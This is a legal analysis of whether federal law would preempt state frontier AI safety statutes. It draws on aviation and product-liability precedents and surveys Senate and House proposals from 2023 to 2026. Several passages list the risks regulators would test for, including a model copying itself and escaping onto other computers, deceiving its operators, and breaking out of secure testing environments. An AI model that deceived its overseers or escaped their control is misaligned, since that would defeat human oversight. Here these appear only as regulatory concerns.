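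Two years later, the Ninth Circuit narrowed federal preemption considerably in *Martin v. Midwest Express Holdings, Inc* (2009). A pregnant woman had fallen from an aircraft's stairs, which had only one handrail, injuring herself and her fetus. The airline settled for $8 million and then tried to recover the money from the manufacturer. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski held that state law governed whether the stairs were defective, since the FAA had barely regulated them. JD Supra's *Midwest v. Braun*, a summary of the decision, explains that federal law now displaces state standards only where the FAA has issued "pervasive regulations".

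Those areas can include employment disputes. In the Ninth Circuit's *Ventress v. Japan Airlines*, a flight engineer claimed that he had lost his job for raising safety concerns. The court held that federal law preempted his state claims because deciding them would have required ruling on pilots' fitness to fly, which the FAA regulates closely. Whistleblowers fared worse here than in *English*, where the nuclear worker's claim survived. California's whistleblower provisions for AI employees could meet the same result, since they would come before the same appeals court.

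A field can also be very small. In *Nat'l Fed. of the Blind v. United Airlines* (2016), the Ninth Circuit decided that one detailed federal regulation occupied the field of making airline ticketing kiosks accessible to disabled passengers. It treated federal rules on other aspects of air travel as irrelevant. The Third Circuit defines the field of aviation safety broadly, but it limited that field in *Elassaad v. Independence Air* (2010). It held that the field did not cover how a crew looks after passengers leaving an aircraft that has stopped, so a man who fell on his way out could rely on state negligence law.

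### Certified designs and state lawsuits

David Sikkelee died in July 2005 when the Cessna he was flying crashed just after takeoff from a small airport in North Carolina. His wife, Jill Sikkelee, blamed the design of the engine's carburettor. She argued that vibration had loosened its screws and let raw fuel leak into the engine. The manufacturer, Lycoming, had a type certificate for the engine.

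Because of *Abdullah*, the trial judge thought he had to find a federal standard of care for engine design. He found the FAA's technical rules almost impossible to turn into jury instructions, and eventually decided that the certificate itself was the standard. He ruled that Lycoming had met its duty because the FAA had certified the engine.

The Third Circuit reversed that ruling in 2016. It held that *Abdullah* did not extend to product liability and that a type certificate does not by itself displace state claims over an aircraft's design. Judge Cheryl Krause found no sign in the 1958 Act or the FAA's regulations that Congress meant to abolish these claims. She also relied on a 1994 act that limits how long people can sue the makers of small aircraft. That act would have been pointless if federal law already barred such suits.

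Lycoming could still argue that a particular claim conflicted with the specifications in its certificate, but it tried this and lost in 2018. LexBlog reports that the court let the claim continue because Lycoming could have applied to change the design and could not show that the FAA would have refused. The reasoning closely resembles that in *Wyeth*, where the drug company could have strengthened its label.

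Airlines and other operators remain in a stronger position. Mondaq's *The Abdullah Rule Remains Alive and Well in Trial Courts* notes that trial judges in the Third Circuit still require proof that an operator broke a federal rule. The same court therefore applies federal standards to an aircraft's operation and state standards to its design.

*Sikkelee* weakens AI developers' argument for preemption, because a type certificate is about the closest thing in existing law to a federal licence for a model. Developers could use the reasoning in *Oneok* to reply that product liability law applies to every manufacturer, while the three state acts do not.

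### Drones

Courts have been more willing to accept state and local rules on small drones, largely because the FAA has said that some such rules are acceptable. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal trial judge in Massachusetts found that Congress had not occupied the field of drone regulation, but he struck down four parts of Newton's ordinance because they conflicted with federal rules. One part required owners to register their drones with the city, although the FAA intended federal registration to be exclusive. Another banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission. Since the FAA generally kept small drones below 400 feet, the ban left them very little space to fly.

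Texas, by contrast, successfully defended a law that bans drones from flying below 400 feet over prisons, sports venues and critical infrastructure such as power plants. Press photographers argued that federal control of the national airspace preempted the law. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected that argument in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024). It noted that in 2016 the FAA had declined to put a preemption clause in its drone rules and had written that some matters "may be best addressed at the State or local level". A 2023 FAA fact sheet also listed low-altitude restrictions over critical infrastructure as an example of a state rule that would probably be valid.

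The law firm Wiley argues in *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments* that the court misread the fact sheet and weakened federal control of the airspace. The fact sheet did reassert federal authority over aviation safety, so the ruling only weakly supports state laws that regulate safety directly.

An AI agency's statements about state law could affect the three state acts in the same way. If the agency publicly accepted additional state reporting, a developer would struggle to argue that the agency had occupied the field. If it set up a federal register of frontier developers and validly made that register exclusive, New York's and Illinois's disclosure statements would be as vulnerable to preemption as Newton's drone registry was.

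### Aircraft and AI models compared

The FAA's system has a plausible AI counterpart at most stages, though some fit much better than others.

| Aviation | Counterpart for frontier models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate for a design | Approval to release a model | Developers can change a model far more often than a manufacturer redesigns an aircraft |
| Production certificate | Probably none | Copying a model's weights produces an identical model |
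| Airworthiness certificates and directives | Monitoring after release, with orders to fix or withdraw a model | A developer can update a model on its own servers at once but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded |
| Pilot and airline certificates | Licences for companies that run models | The developer often runs the model itself |
| Control of shared airspace | No close equivalent | Two models in use at the same time do not collide |

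A court that tried to follow the Third Circuit would have trouble separating the design of a model from its operation. A developer that publishes a model's weights for others to run resembles Lycoming, which made and sold an engine, but one that serves the model from its own data centres resembles an aircraft manufacturer that also runs the airline. A state could call a harmful answer from the model a design defect, governed by state law under *Sikkelee*, while the developer could call it a failure in operation, governed by federal law under *Abdullah*. Safety frameworks cover both design and operation.

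Shared airspace is the biggest weakness in the comparison. A curfew in Burbank pushes flights into other hours and other cities' airports, so the FAA cannot manage traffic properly if each city sets its own curfew. If California made a developer wait thirty days before releasing a model there, people in Texas could use the model in the meantime. The developer might prefer to delay the release everywhere, but that would not force other companies to change their schedules.

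State rules on how developers train models more closely resemble the problem in *Burbank*, because they affect the single version of a model that every state receives. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that model development is a national market, because training costs a great deal up front while serving another customer costs relatively little. They think this strengthens the case for federal rules on development, while states remain well placed to regulate many uses of AI. Their argument gives Congress a good reason to displace some state laws, but it is not evidence that Congress has done so in a statute that does not mention those laws.

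Aviation resembles AI more closely than nuclear power does in its commercial structure. A reactor stays in one state, but a company develops an aircraft design or an AI model once and then supplies it across the country. Private companies were also building aircraft long before the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, and the industry did not begin as a federal monopoly.

The aviation cases are also useful because courts inferred a preempted field without a provision like section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act. A new AI statute would probably lack such a provision too. But omitting it leaves the field's limits unclear, and the Third and Ninth Circuits have spent years working them out.

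Nuclear power is a better comparison than aviation for weapons and secrecy, and so for arguing that the federal interest is dominant, because aviation regulation is mostly about preventing accidents.

Before Congress acted, states had also regulated aviation less than they now regulate frontier AI. In 1958 a Senate committee described aviation as subject to "little or no regulation by States or local authorities", whereas California, New York and Illinois have already enacted frontier AI safety laws. Justice Stone's argument in *Hines* about well-known state laws is therefore easier to make for AI than it was for aviation.

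### What aviation predicts for a published safety framework

Suppose Congress created an agency like the FAA to regulate frontier models and copied the 1958 Act's savings clause and minimum standards, again without expressly displacing state safety laws. California would still want developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

Under *PG&E*, that duty would probably be preempted because California adopted it to prevent catastrophic harm. A state could object that the nuclear cases depend on section 274, but a court that accepted the nuclear comparison anyway would have little reason to uphold a law whose stated purpose is safety.

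The broad view in *Abdullah* leads to a similar result. If federal law supplied every safety standard for frontier models, California could not penalise a developer for departing from a framework that state law required it to write. SB 53's duty to publish might also be preempted, even if the statute is described as a transparency law, because *Abdullah* and *Montalvo* were partly about failures to warn passengers. The savings clause would offer limited help because it preserves remedies, and a duty to publish is not a remedy.

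*Martin* is more favourable to California, and a federal challenge to SB 53 would normally reach the court that decided *Martin*. The judges would ask whether the federal agency had pervasively regulated safety frameworks in particular. If the agency tested models and approved their release but had no rules on what developers must publish, California's publication duty would probably survive. *Sikkelee* supports the same answer, because federal approval of a design did not excuse the manufacturer from state duties concerning that design. Other appeals courts would hear challenges to the New York and Illinois acts and could define the preempted field more broadly.

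California's position under *Martin* would become much weaker if the agency later issued detailed rules on what a framework must contain, how often to update it and what to redact. The kiosk case suggests that a single thorough regulation could be enough to do this. Bullock recommends that Congress expressly displace state transparency duties for frontier developers when it enacts federal ones.

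## What the Senate proposals since 2023 would create

The aviation forecast assumed an agency that approves models and keeps writing rules for them. The Senate has heard proposals for such an agency since 2023, and four senators published a fairly complete plan for one in 2024. But S. 2938, whose sponsors were still pressing for a vote in September 2026, is weaker. It would require developers to join a federal testing programme before releasing frontier models, but would not require the models to pass the tests.

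That gap matters for preemption because, where no text protected the states, courts have usually asked what Congress gave a federal agency to decide.

### Sam Altman's licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. In his opening statement Altman suggested that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for models above some level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked what rules he would write, Altman went further and proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. It would apply safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other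 computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

Altman thought a threshold based on training compute would be easier to write into law, but one based on a list of capabilities would be more accurate. He warned that a compute threshold would have to change, because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less compute.

Senator Lindsey Graham compared this with nuclear power at the same hearing, pointing out that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license from the NRC. Of the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a system reached the wider public, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to build on existing regulators. Altman did not address state law in his answer to Kennedy. No state had a frontier AI statute at the time, so we can infer little from this about what OpenAI wanted to happen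 to such laws.

Altman supported an AI licensing agency in 2023 but later turned against prior approval. At a Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, he agreed with Senator Ted Cruz that a heavy-handed European-style approval process would be "disastrous". A year later, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework that draws on the emerging consensus in state frontier safety laws. It also called for Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards body in the Commerce Department.

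### Licensing plans from 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* on 8 September 2023. They proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A company would have to maintain programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences.

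The senators used "register" and "license" rather loosely. But a licence would depend on those programmes, so the body could presumably refuse a company that lacked them, which makes this licensing in the strict sense. The body would seem to license companies rather than individual models, so the nearest equivalent in aviation is an airline's certificate, not the type certificate for an aircraft design.

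The senators also wanted the oversight body to cooperate with other enforcers, and suggested considering "concurrent enforcement authority" for state attorneys general. That authority would let attorneys general enforce the federal rules, but it would not guarantee that state AI laws survive, because Congress can give states enforcement power and displace their own laws in the same statute. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, for example, lets state attorneys general sue senders of unlawful commercial email but preempts most state laws written specifically for commercial email. The senators did not turn the licensing plan into a bill.

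The plan closest to nuclear licensing came from Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King in April 2024. Their framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, provided the model was either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. It had three stages:

- Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would report big transactions and check who their customers were.
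- Developers would notify the federal overseer before a training run, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft.
- Before release, the developer would submit to an evaluation and obtain a licence.

The evaluators would consider only whether the developer had put in enough safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, while the developer of a riskier one could offer it only to vetted customers or for limited public use. The senators left open who would decide, and listed as possibilities the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency and a coordinating body drawn from several agencies.

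*AI Governance at the Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the framework as its federal case study, alongside SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Both aimed at a small number of very powerful models. The senators did not say what should happen to a state law like SB 1047 if Congress adopted their plan. Their list of dangers was narrower than the one in the three state acts, leaving out a model's escape from human control.

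In December 2024 the same four senators and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire introduced a bill based on the framework, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It assigned the decisions to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would have reviewed frontier models before their release. The bill does not appear to have contained a clause displacing or preserving state law. Its sponsors had little time to add one, because the bill lapsed about two weeks later when the 118th Congress ended. Romney, its lead sponsor, retired at the same time.

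### What a developer would have to do under S. 2938

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a different design in 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law.

It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state acts, but reaches more companies. A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Because there is no revenue threshold, a start-up that heavily modified a very large open model could have the same duties as OpenAI, whereas California reserves most of its duties for large companies.

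A company counts as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run. It must then join the programme and, on request, give the Energy Department any materials the programme needs, which may include the model's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its design.

Section 4 forbids anyone from deploying a covered system without having met those duties. Deploying means giving people outside the company access, for instance by selling the system or publishing it as open source. A company that used the system only internally would still have to take part in the programme. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. By comparison, California can seek at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

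Suppose a developer joins the programme and hands over everything the department requests. Testers try to defeat the model's safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those they expect from real attackers, and find that the model gives expert help with a biological weapon. The department must give the developer a formal report identifying the risks and develop recommendations for containing them. It has no stated power to make the developer follow them or to refuse permission for release. On the most natural reading, the developer could then publish the model without violating the Act.

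Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* more accurately reported that developers would have to submit information and could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements.

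The Energy Department might still acquire some power to delay releases. The bill does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing a test. If participating means completing the tests, the department could delay a model's release by testing slowly or asking for more data. If it means enrolling and cooperating, a company could release the model during testing. The bill provides no certificate of compliance and no special procedure for appeals. A developer facing a fine of at least $1 million a day would probably wait for the department to finish, even if its lawyers thought the bill allowed an earlier release.

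The NRC also collects detailed technical information, but it uses that information to decide whether to license a plant, while the Energy Department would use it to produce a report. The AEC had broad power to make safety rules, whereas the only rule that S. 2938 expressly lets the Energy Secretary propose is a new definition of the systems the bill covers. That definition would need a joint resolution of Congress to take effect.

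### A licensing plan for Congress to consider later

S. 2938 mentions licensing only in its instructions for a later plan. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. The Secretary must also advise Congress whether to create a new office or agency, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. None of these recommendations would bind a developer unless Congress passed another statute.

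The sponsors say they want Congress to base regulatory decisions on the programme's test results, which explains this design. Testing before regulating is reasonable while experts still disagree about how to measure a model's dangers. But for a year or more, and possibly much longer, the bill would not stop a company from releasing a model that federal testers had found dangerous.

The programme would study a wider range of problems than the state acts, which concentrate on catastrophic risks. Its "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control, use of a model as a weapon by an enemy of the United States, threats to critical infrastructure, attempts by a model to deceive its operators, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. Loss of control covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so it would include many ordinary software failures.

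The sponsors also asked for options in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. They define it as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The options must include "potential nationalization". Nationalization would come closer to the AEC's original monopoly than anything else in the Senate proposals, but the bill only calls for studying it and gives nobody the power to carry it out.

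The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deploying without taking part has no expiry date of its own, though it is hard to see how it could operate without a programme to join.

S. 2938 contains neither an express preemption clause nor a savings clause, and does not mention state AI laws. Its sponsors introduced it on 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so they wrote it before any state had enacted a frontier AI safety law. Their silence is therefore poor evidence of whether they wanted to displace such laws or keep them. If Congress passed the same text now, it would do so with three well-known state acts already in place, and a state's lawyers could repeat Justice Stone's argument from *Hines*.

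The federal tests could still conflict with Illinois's audits in practice. The Energy Department's tests would be classified, while Illinois's outside auditors are entitled to see unredacted material. An auditor without a security clearance could not lawfully read a classified report on the model. Illinois would probably have to do without that report, but the rest of the audit could go ahead.

### A duty of care and a power to block releases

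By 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different kind of bill, on the worst risks from AI. They had published no text, so public information about the bill comes mostly from unnamed aides and lobbyists.

The Reuters report *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) says the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In ordinary negligence law, a duty of care requires reasonable precautions, and a court usually decides afterwards whether someone took them. The senators were considering an earlier check, and Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might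 be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, though the senators had not agreed how much power to give the government. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. As Rozen described it, this would be a power to intervene rather than a licence, but it would differ little from a licence if the final bill made companies submit every frontier model and wait while officials decided whether to intervene.

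*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the dispute as one over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to assist cyberattacks or weapons development. Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges". Whoever ran the tests could strongly influence what counted as reasonable care.

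Unlike the sponsors of S. 2938, these senators planned to address state law. Part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, and one of Rozen's sources gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example. Stan's article describes the draft as overriding "state AI laws", which is broader than what Rozen reported. A safety framework under SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in one document, so if Congress displaced state law only on weapons, California might still be able to punish a company for breaking its commitments on loss of control.

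Some advocacy groups objected to displacing state law in exchange for weaker federal rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations asked for mandatory standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that let states add further rules. Cruz wanted nearly the opposite on state rules, a federal standard that dealt with "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

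On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far to go, with Cantwell raising concerns in public. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), which described it as unclear whether there would be a bill to introduce before the November election.

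### Cantwell's standards and the NSA bill

Cantwell published her own framework on 7 October. Unlike S. 2938, it would require a model to meet a standard before release. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, set measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would address cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, and AI agents that break out of secure testing environments. Under the framework, a developer should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets the standards.

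This would be a considerable change for NIST, which is known mainly for measurement and voluntary standards. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would have had NIST's AI centre develop voluntary testing standards. Her October framework makes the standards enforceable.

It is still not strictly a licence, because an independent auditor would make the decision rather than a public authority, but the practical effect could be much the same. The auditor would apply federal standards, so a developer challenging a state law would have a stronger case than under S. 2938.

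But Cantwell's plan is a list of principles. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that it contains no legislative text and leaves enforcement for later negotiation. A committee aide told the reporter that penalties might be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that the framework could become more than one bill. The article mentions a state role only in passing, saying that the federal government would help states and cities protect critical infrastructure from AI-powered attacks. Cantwell has opposed broad preemption before, supporting the July 2025 amendment, adopted 99 to 1, that removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

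*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another plan for federal standards, takes some of its details from how the government supervises nuclear facilities. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department already does with nuclear facilities, and publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, rather like the NRC inspectors at nuclear plants. These measures would give a court more federal decisions to cite, but they do not reproduce section 274, in which Congress divided authority with the states.

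The American AI Security Act is a House bill, although people often discuss it alongside the Senate plans. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 18 September 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access before release. The NSA would check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

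Gottheimer had complained in June that President Trump's new executive order on AI was "purely voluntary" and lacked "real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He wanted companies to share dangerous models with the government before release. Mills, in a brief secondary account, describes a duty to give the NSA access but mentions no power to refuse a release. If the bill contains no such power, it has the same weakness as S. 2938, because a company could release a model even after the NSA had found it dangerous.

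### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, it went to the Commerce Committee, which put it before Cruz, who was negotiating a different bill. In September 2026 the two sponsors wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They argued that recent hacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that industry-led testing was not enough. There is no sign that the vote took place. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

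Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had apparently not introduced a bill by early December either. Roll Call reported in October that Thune was still working on one and that Cantwell was not involved in negotiating it. Cantwell's framework remained a set of principles. The American AI Security Act had not reached a floor vote when Mills wrote in September, and it will lapse on the same day as S. 2938 unless Congress passes it first.

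Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill of this kind needs support from both parties. It must then pass the House, where Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have been promoting their own comprehensive bill, the FRONTIER Act. Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September against smothering innovation with burdensome rules, and the White House had already ruled out mandatory licensing in its June executive order. A future Congress could still take up the stricter plans from 2023 and 2024, but their drafters would have to decide what to do about state laws passed since then.

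| Proposal | Who it covers | What the developer may not do first | Who decides | Standard | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (May 2023) | Developers above a threshold of capability or compute | Work above the threshold without a licence | New agency | Safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities | Not addressed |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Operate without a licence | Independent oversight body | Programmes for risk, testing, data and incidents | Possible role for state attorneys general in enforcement |
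| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework (April 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or meant for certain sensitive fields | Release a model without a licence | Existing department, coordinating body or new agency | Sufficient safeguards against four dangers | Not addressed |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Frontier models | Release a model before federal review | New office in the Commerce Department | Safeguards against extreme risks | No clause known |
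| S. 2938 (September 2025) | Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 operations | Release a system without taking part in testing | Energy Department tests but has no stated power to refuse | None | Not addressed |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks (2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | Nothing reported, but the government could block a release | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | States could not enforce laws on certain risks |
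| Cantwell framework (October 2026) | AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Release a model before an independent audit | Independent auditors | Standards set by NIST | No position reported |
| American AI Security Act (House, September 2026) | The most powerful models | Release a model before giving the NSA access | NSA evaluates; no power to refuse reported | None reported | No position reported |

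## How an express preemption clause changes the question

Most of the Senate plans would leave a court to guess what should happen to state AI laws. The main House proposals of 2026 address the question directly, and one of them, the FRONTIER Act, has a section on it. If Congress enacted an express preemption clause, a developer challenging SB 53 would begin with the clause's wording rather than with *Rice* or the nuclear cases. Judges would still have to decide what happens to a state law that the clause does not mention.

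### What happens outside the clause

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. A 1969 federal act limited her family's lawsuit against three cigarette makers by forbidding states to impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), Justice John Paul Stevens looked only at the wording of the federal cigarette statutes, not at whether Congress had implicitly taken over the whole field. He reasoned that when Congress defines how far a statute displaces state law, it implies that state law beyond that point survives. The family therefore could not argue that advertisements after 1969 needed stronger warnings, but could still sue over broken promises and fraud.

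Lower courts began treating this as a firm rule, and the Supreme Court corrected them in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995). The case arose from two crashes in Georgia involving trucks without antilock brakes. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Cipollone* supports at most an inference that an express clause rules out implied preemption. He then looked for a conflict and found none, because a court had suspended the federal brake standard years earlier and nothing had replaced it.

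Five years later, in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an implied conflict did defeat a claim. Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued the company for defective design. The federal car safety statute had an express preemption clause and a savings clause under which compliance with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court held, five to four, that the express clause did not bar her claim but that ordinary conflict preemption did. The Department of Transportation had wanted manufacturers to introduce a mix of safety devices gradually, and a duty to put airbags in every 1987 car would have frustrated that plan.

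*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited *Geier*. The Court allowed a suit over a lap-only seat belt, even though a federal rule had let manufacturers choose that type, because preserving the choice was not an important aim of the rule.

A court would therefore read the clause first, presume that other state law survives, and then check for conflicts. It would have difficulty finding that Congress had occupied a field wider than the clause, because Congress would already have listed the subjects it wanted to take over. But the court would not presume in the states' favor when deciding what the listed subjects cover. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to apply the presumption against preemption to an express clause and looked to its plain wording.

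To be valid, an express preemption clause must also rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and be best read as regulating private actors. Justice Samuel Alito explained this test in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about a 1992 federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. New Jersey repealed some of its betting bans anyway, and the sports leagues sued. The Court ruled for the state because Congress can regulate people and companies but cannot tell state legislatures which laws to pass or keep. The 1978 airline clause is worded as an order to states, but it meets the test because it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules.

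The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly meet the *Murphy* test too. It also restricts what states may "adopt or enforce", but it imposes many federal duties on developers and frees them from competing state duties. A moratorium on state AI laws with no federal rules for developers would be easier to attack under *Murphy*, though its defenders could answer that it gave developers a right to operate free of those laws.

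### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and the date of introduction as 23 July 2026. Like S. 2938, it will lapse unless this Congress passes it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, hire an outside auditor every year, and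 keep a disclosure statement on file.

The top tier covers companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These companies must also retain a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. Unlike Illinois's auditors, the assessor must judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, meaning good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

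The assessor reports at least every six months and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action", and those rules might require it. The models themselves would not need a licence.

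Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could still suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

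If the bill did not mention state law, a developer would have trouble showing that the bill occupied a field, because no federal official would have approved a particular model the way the AEC approved a reactor by licensing it. Section 9 makes that argument less important because it would bar states from imposing new duties on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The section covers AI models of any size, not only frontier models. It preserves generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, rules on a state's own use of AI, and most regulation of the companies and people who deploy or use AI systems.

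| State rule | One of the three subjects? |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes |
| Reporting incidents to a state office | Yes |
| Illinois's yearly outside audit | Yes |
| Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | Probably, since section 9 mentions registration |
| State approval before a model's release | Yes |
| Obeying a published safety framework | Unclear |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Probably not |
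| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Probably not |
| State order to shut down a model | Probably not |

California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The state could argue that the duty to follow a framework survives because it is not a duty to disclose, audit or report. A developer would answer that California cannot enforce a framework once it has lost the power to require one. The state might reply that the developer still has a framework because federal law requires one.

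The effect on whistleblower protection is clearer. Section 9 covers disclosures and reports made "by a developer", not by its employees, so the California and Illinois provisions would continue to protect whistleblowers. This matters because the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

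### A state ban on dangerous releases

Suppose a state bans developers from releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and lets its attorney general sue violators. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but the Act's replacement text omits it.

The ban does not require a company to disclose anything, hire an auditor or report an incident. The closest wording in section 9 covers outside checks on whether a developer complies with "any requirement" about releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. That wording separates the check from the requirement and displaces only state rules on the check. The same passage also covers any state duty to obtain "approval" as a condition of release. Section 9 would therefore preempt a state licence, but probably not a ban that a court enforces after release.

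A developer could point to the part of section 9 that lets states regulate how people deploy and use AI. That part applies only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". This condition suggests that the drafters disliked state rules on release, but it only limits what the savings clause protects. A law outside the savings clause is not preempted unless it falls within one of the three subjects.

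The state would have a practical problem proving its case. It could not demand test results before release, because that would be a disclosure duty, but it could probably get them during a lawsuit under the ordinary rules for gathering evidence, which apply to every defendant.

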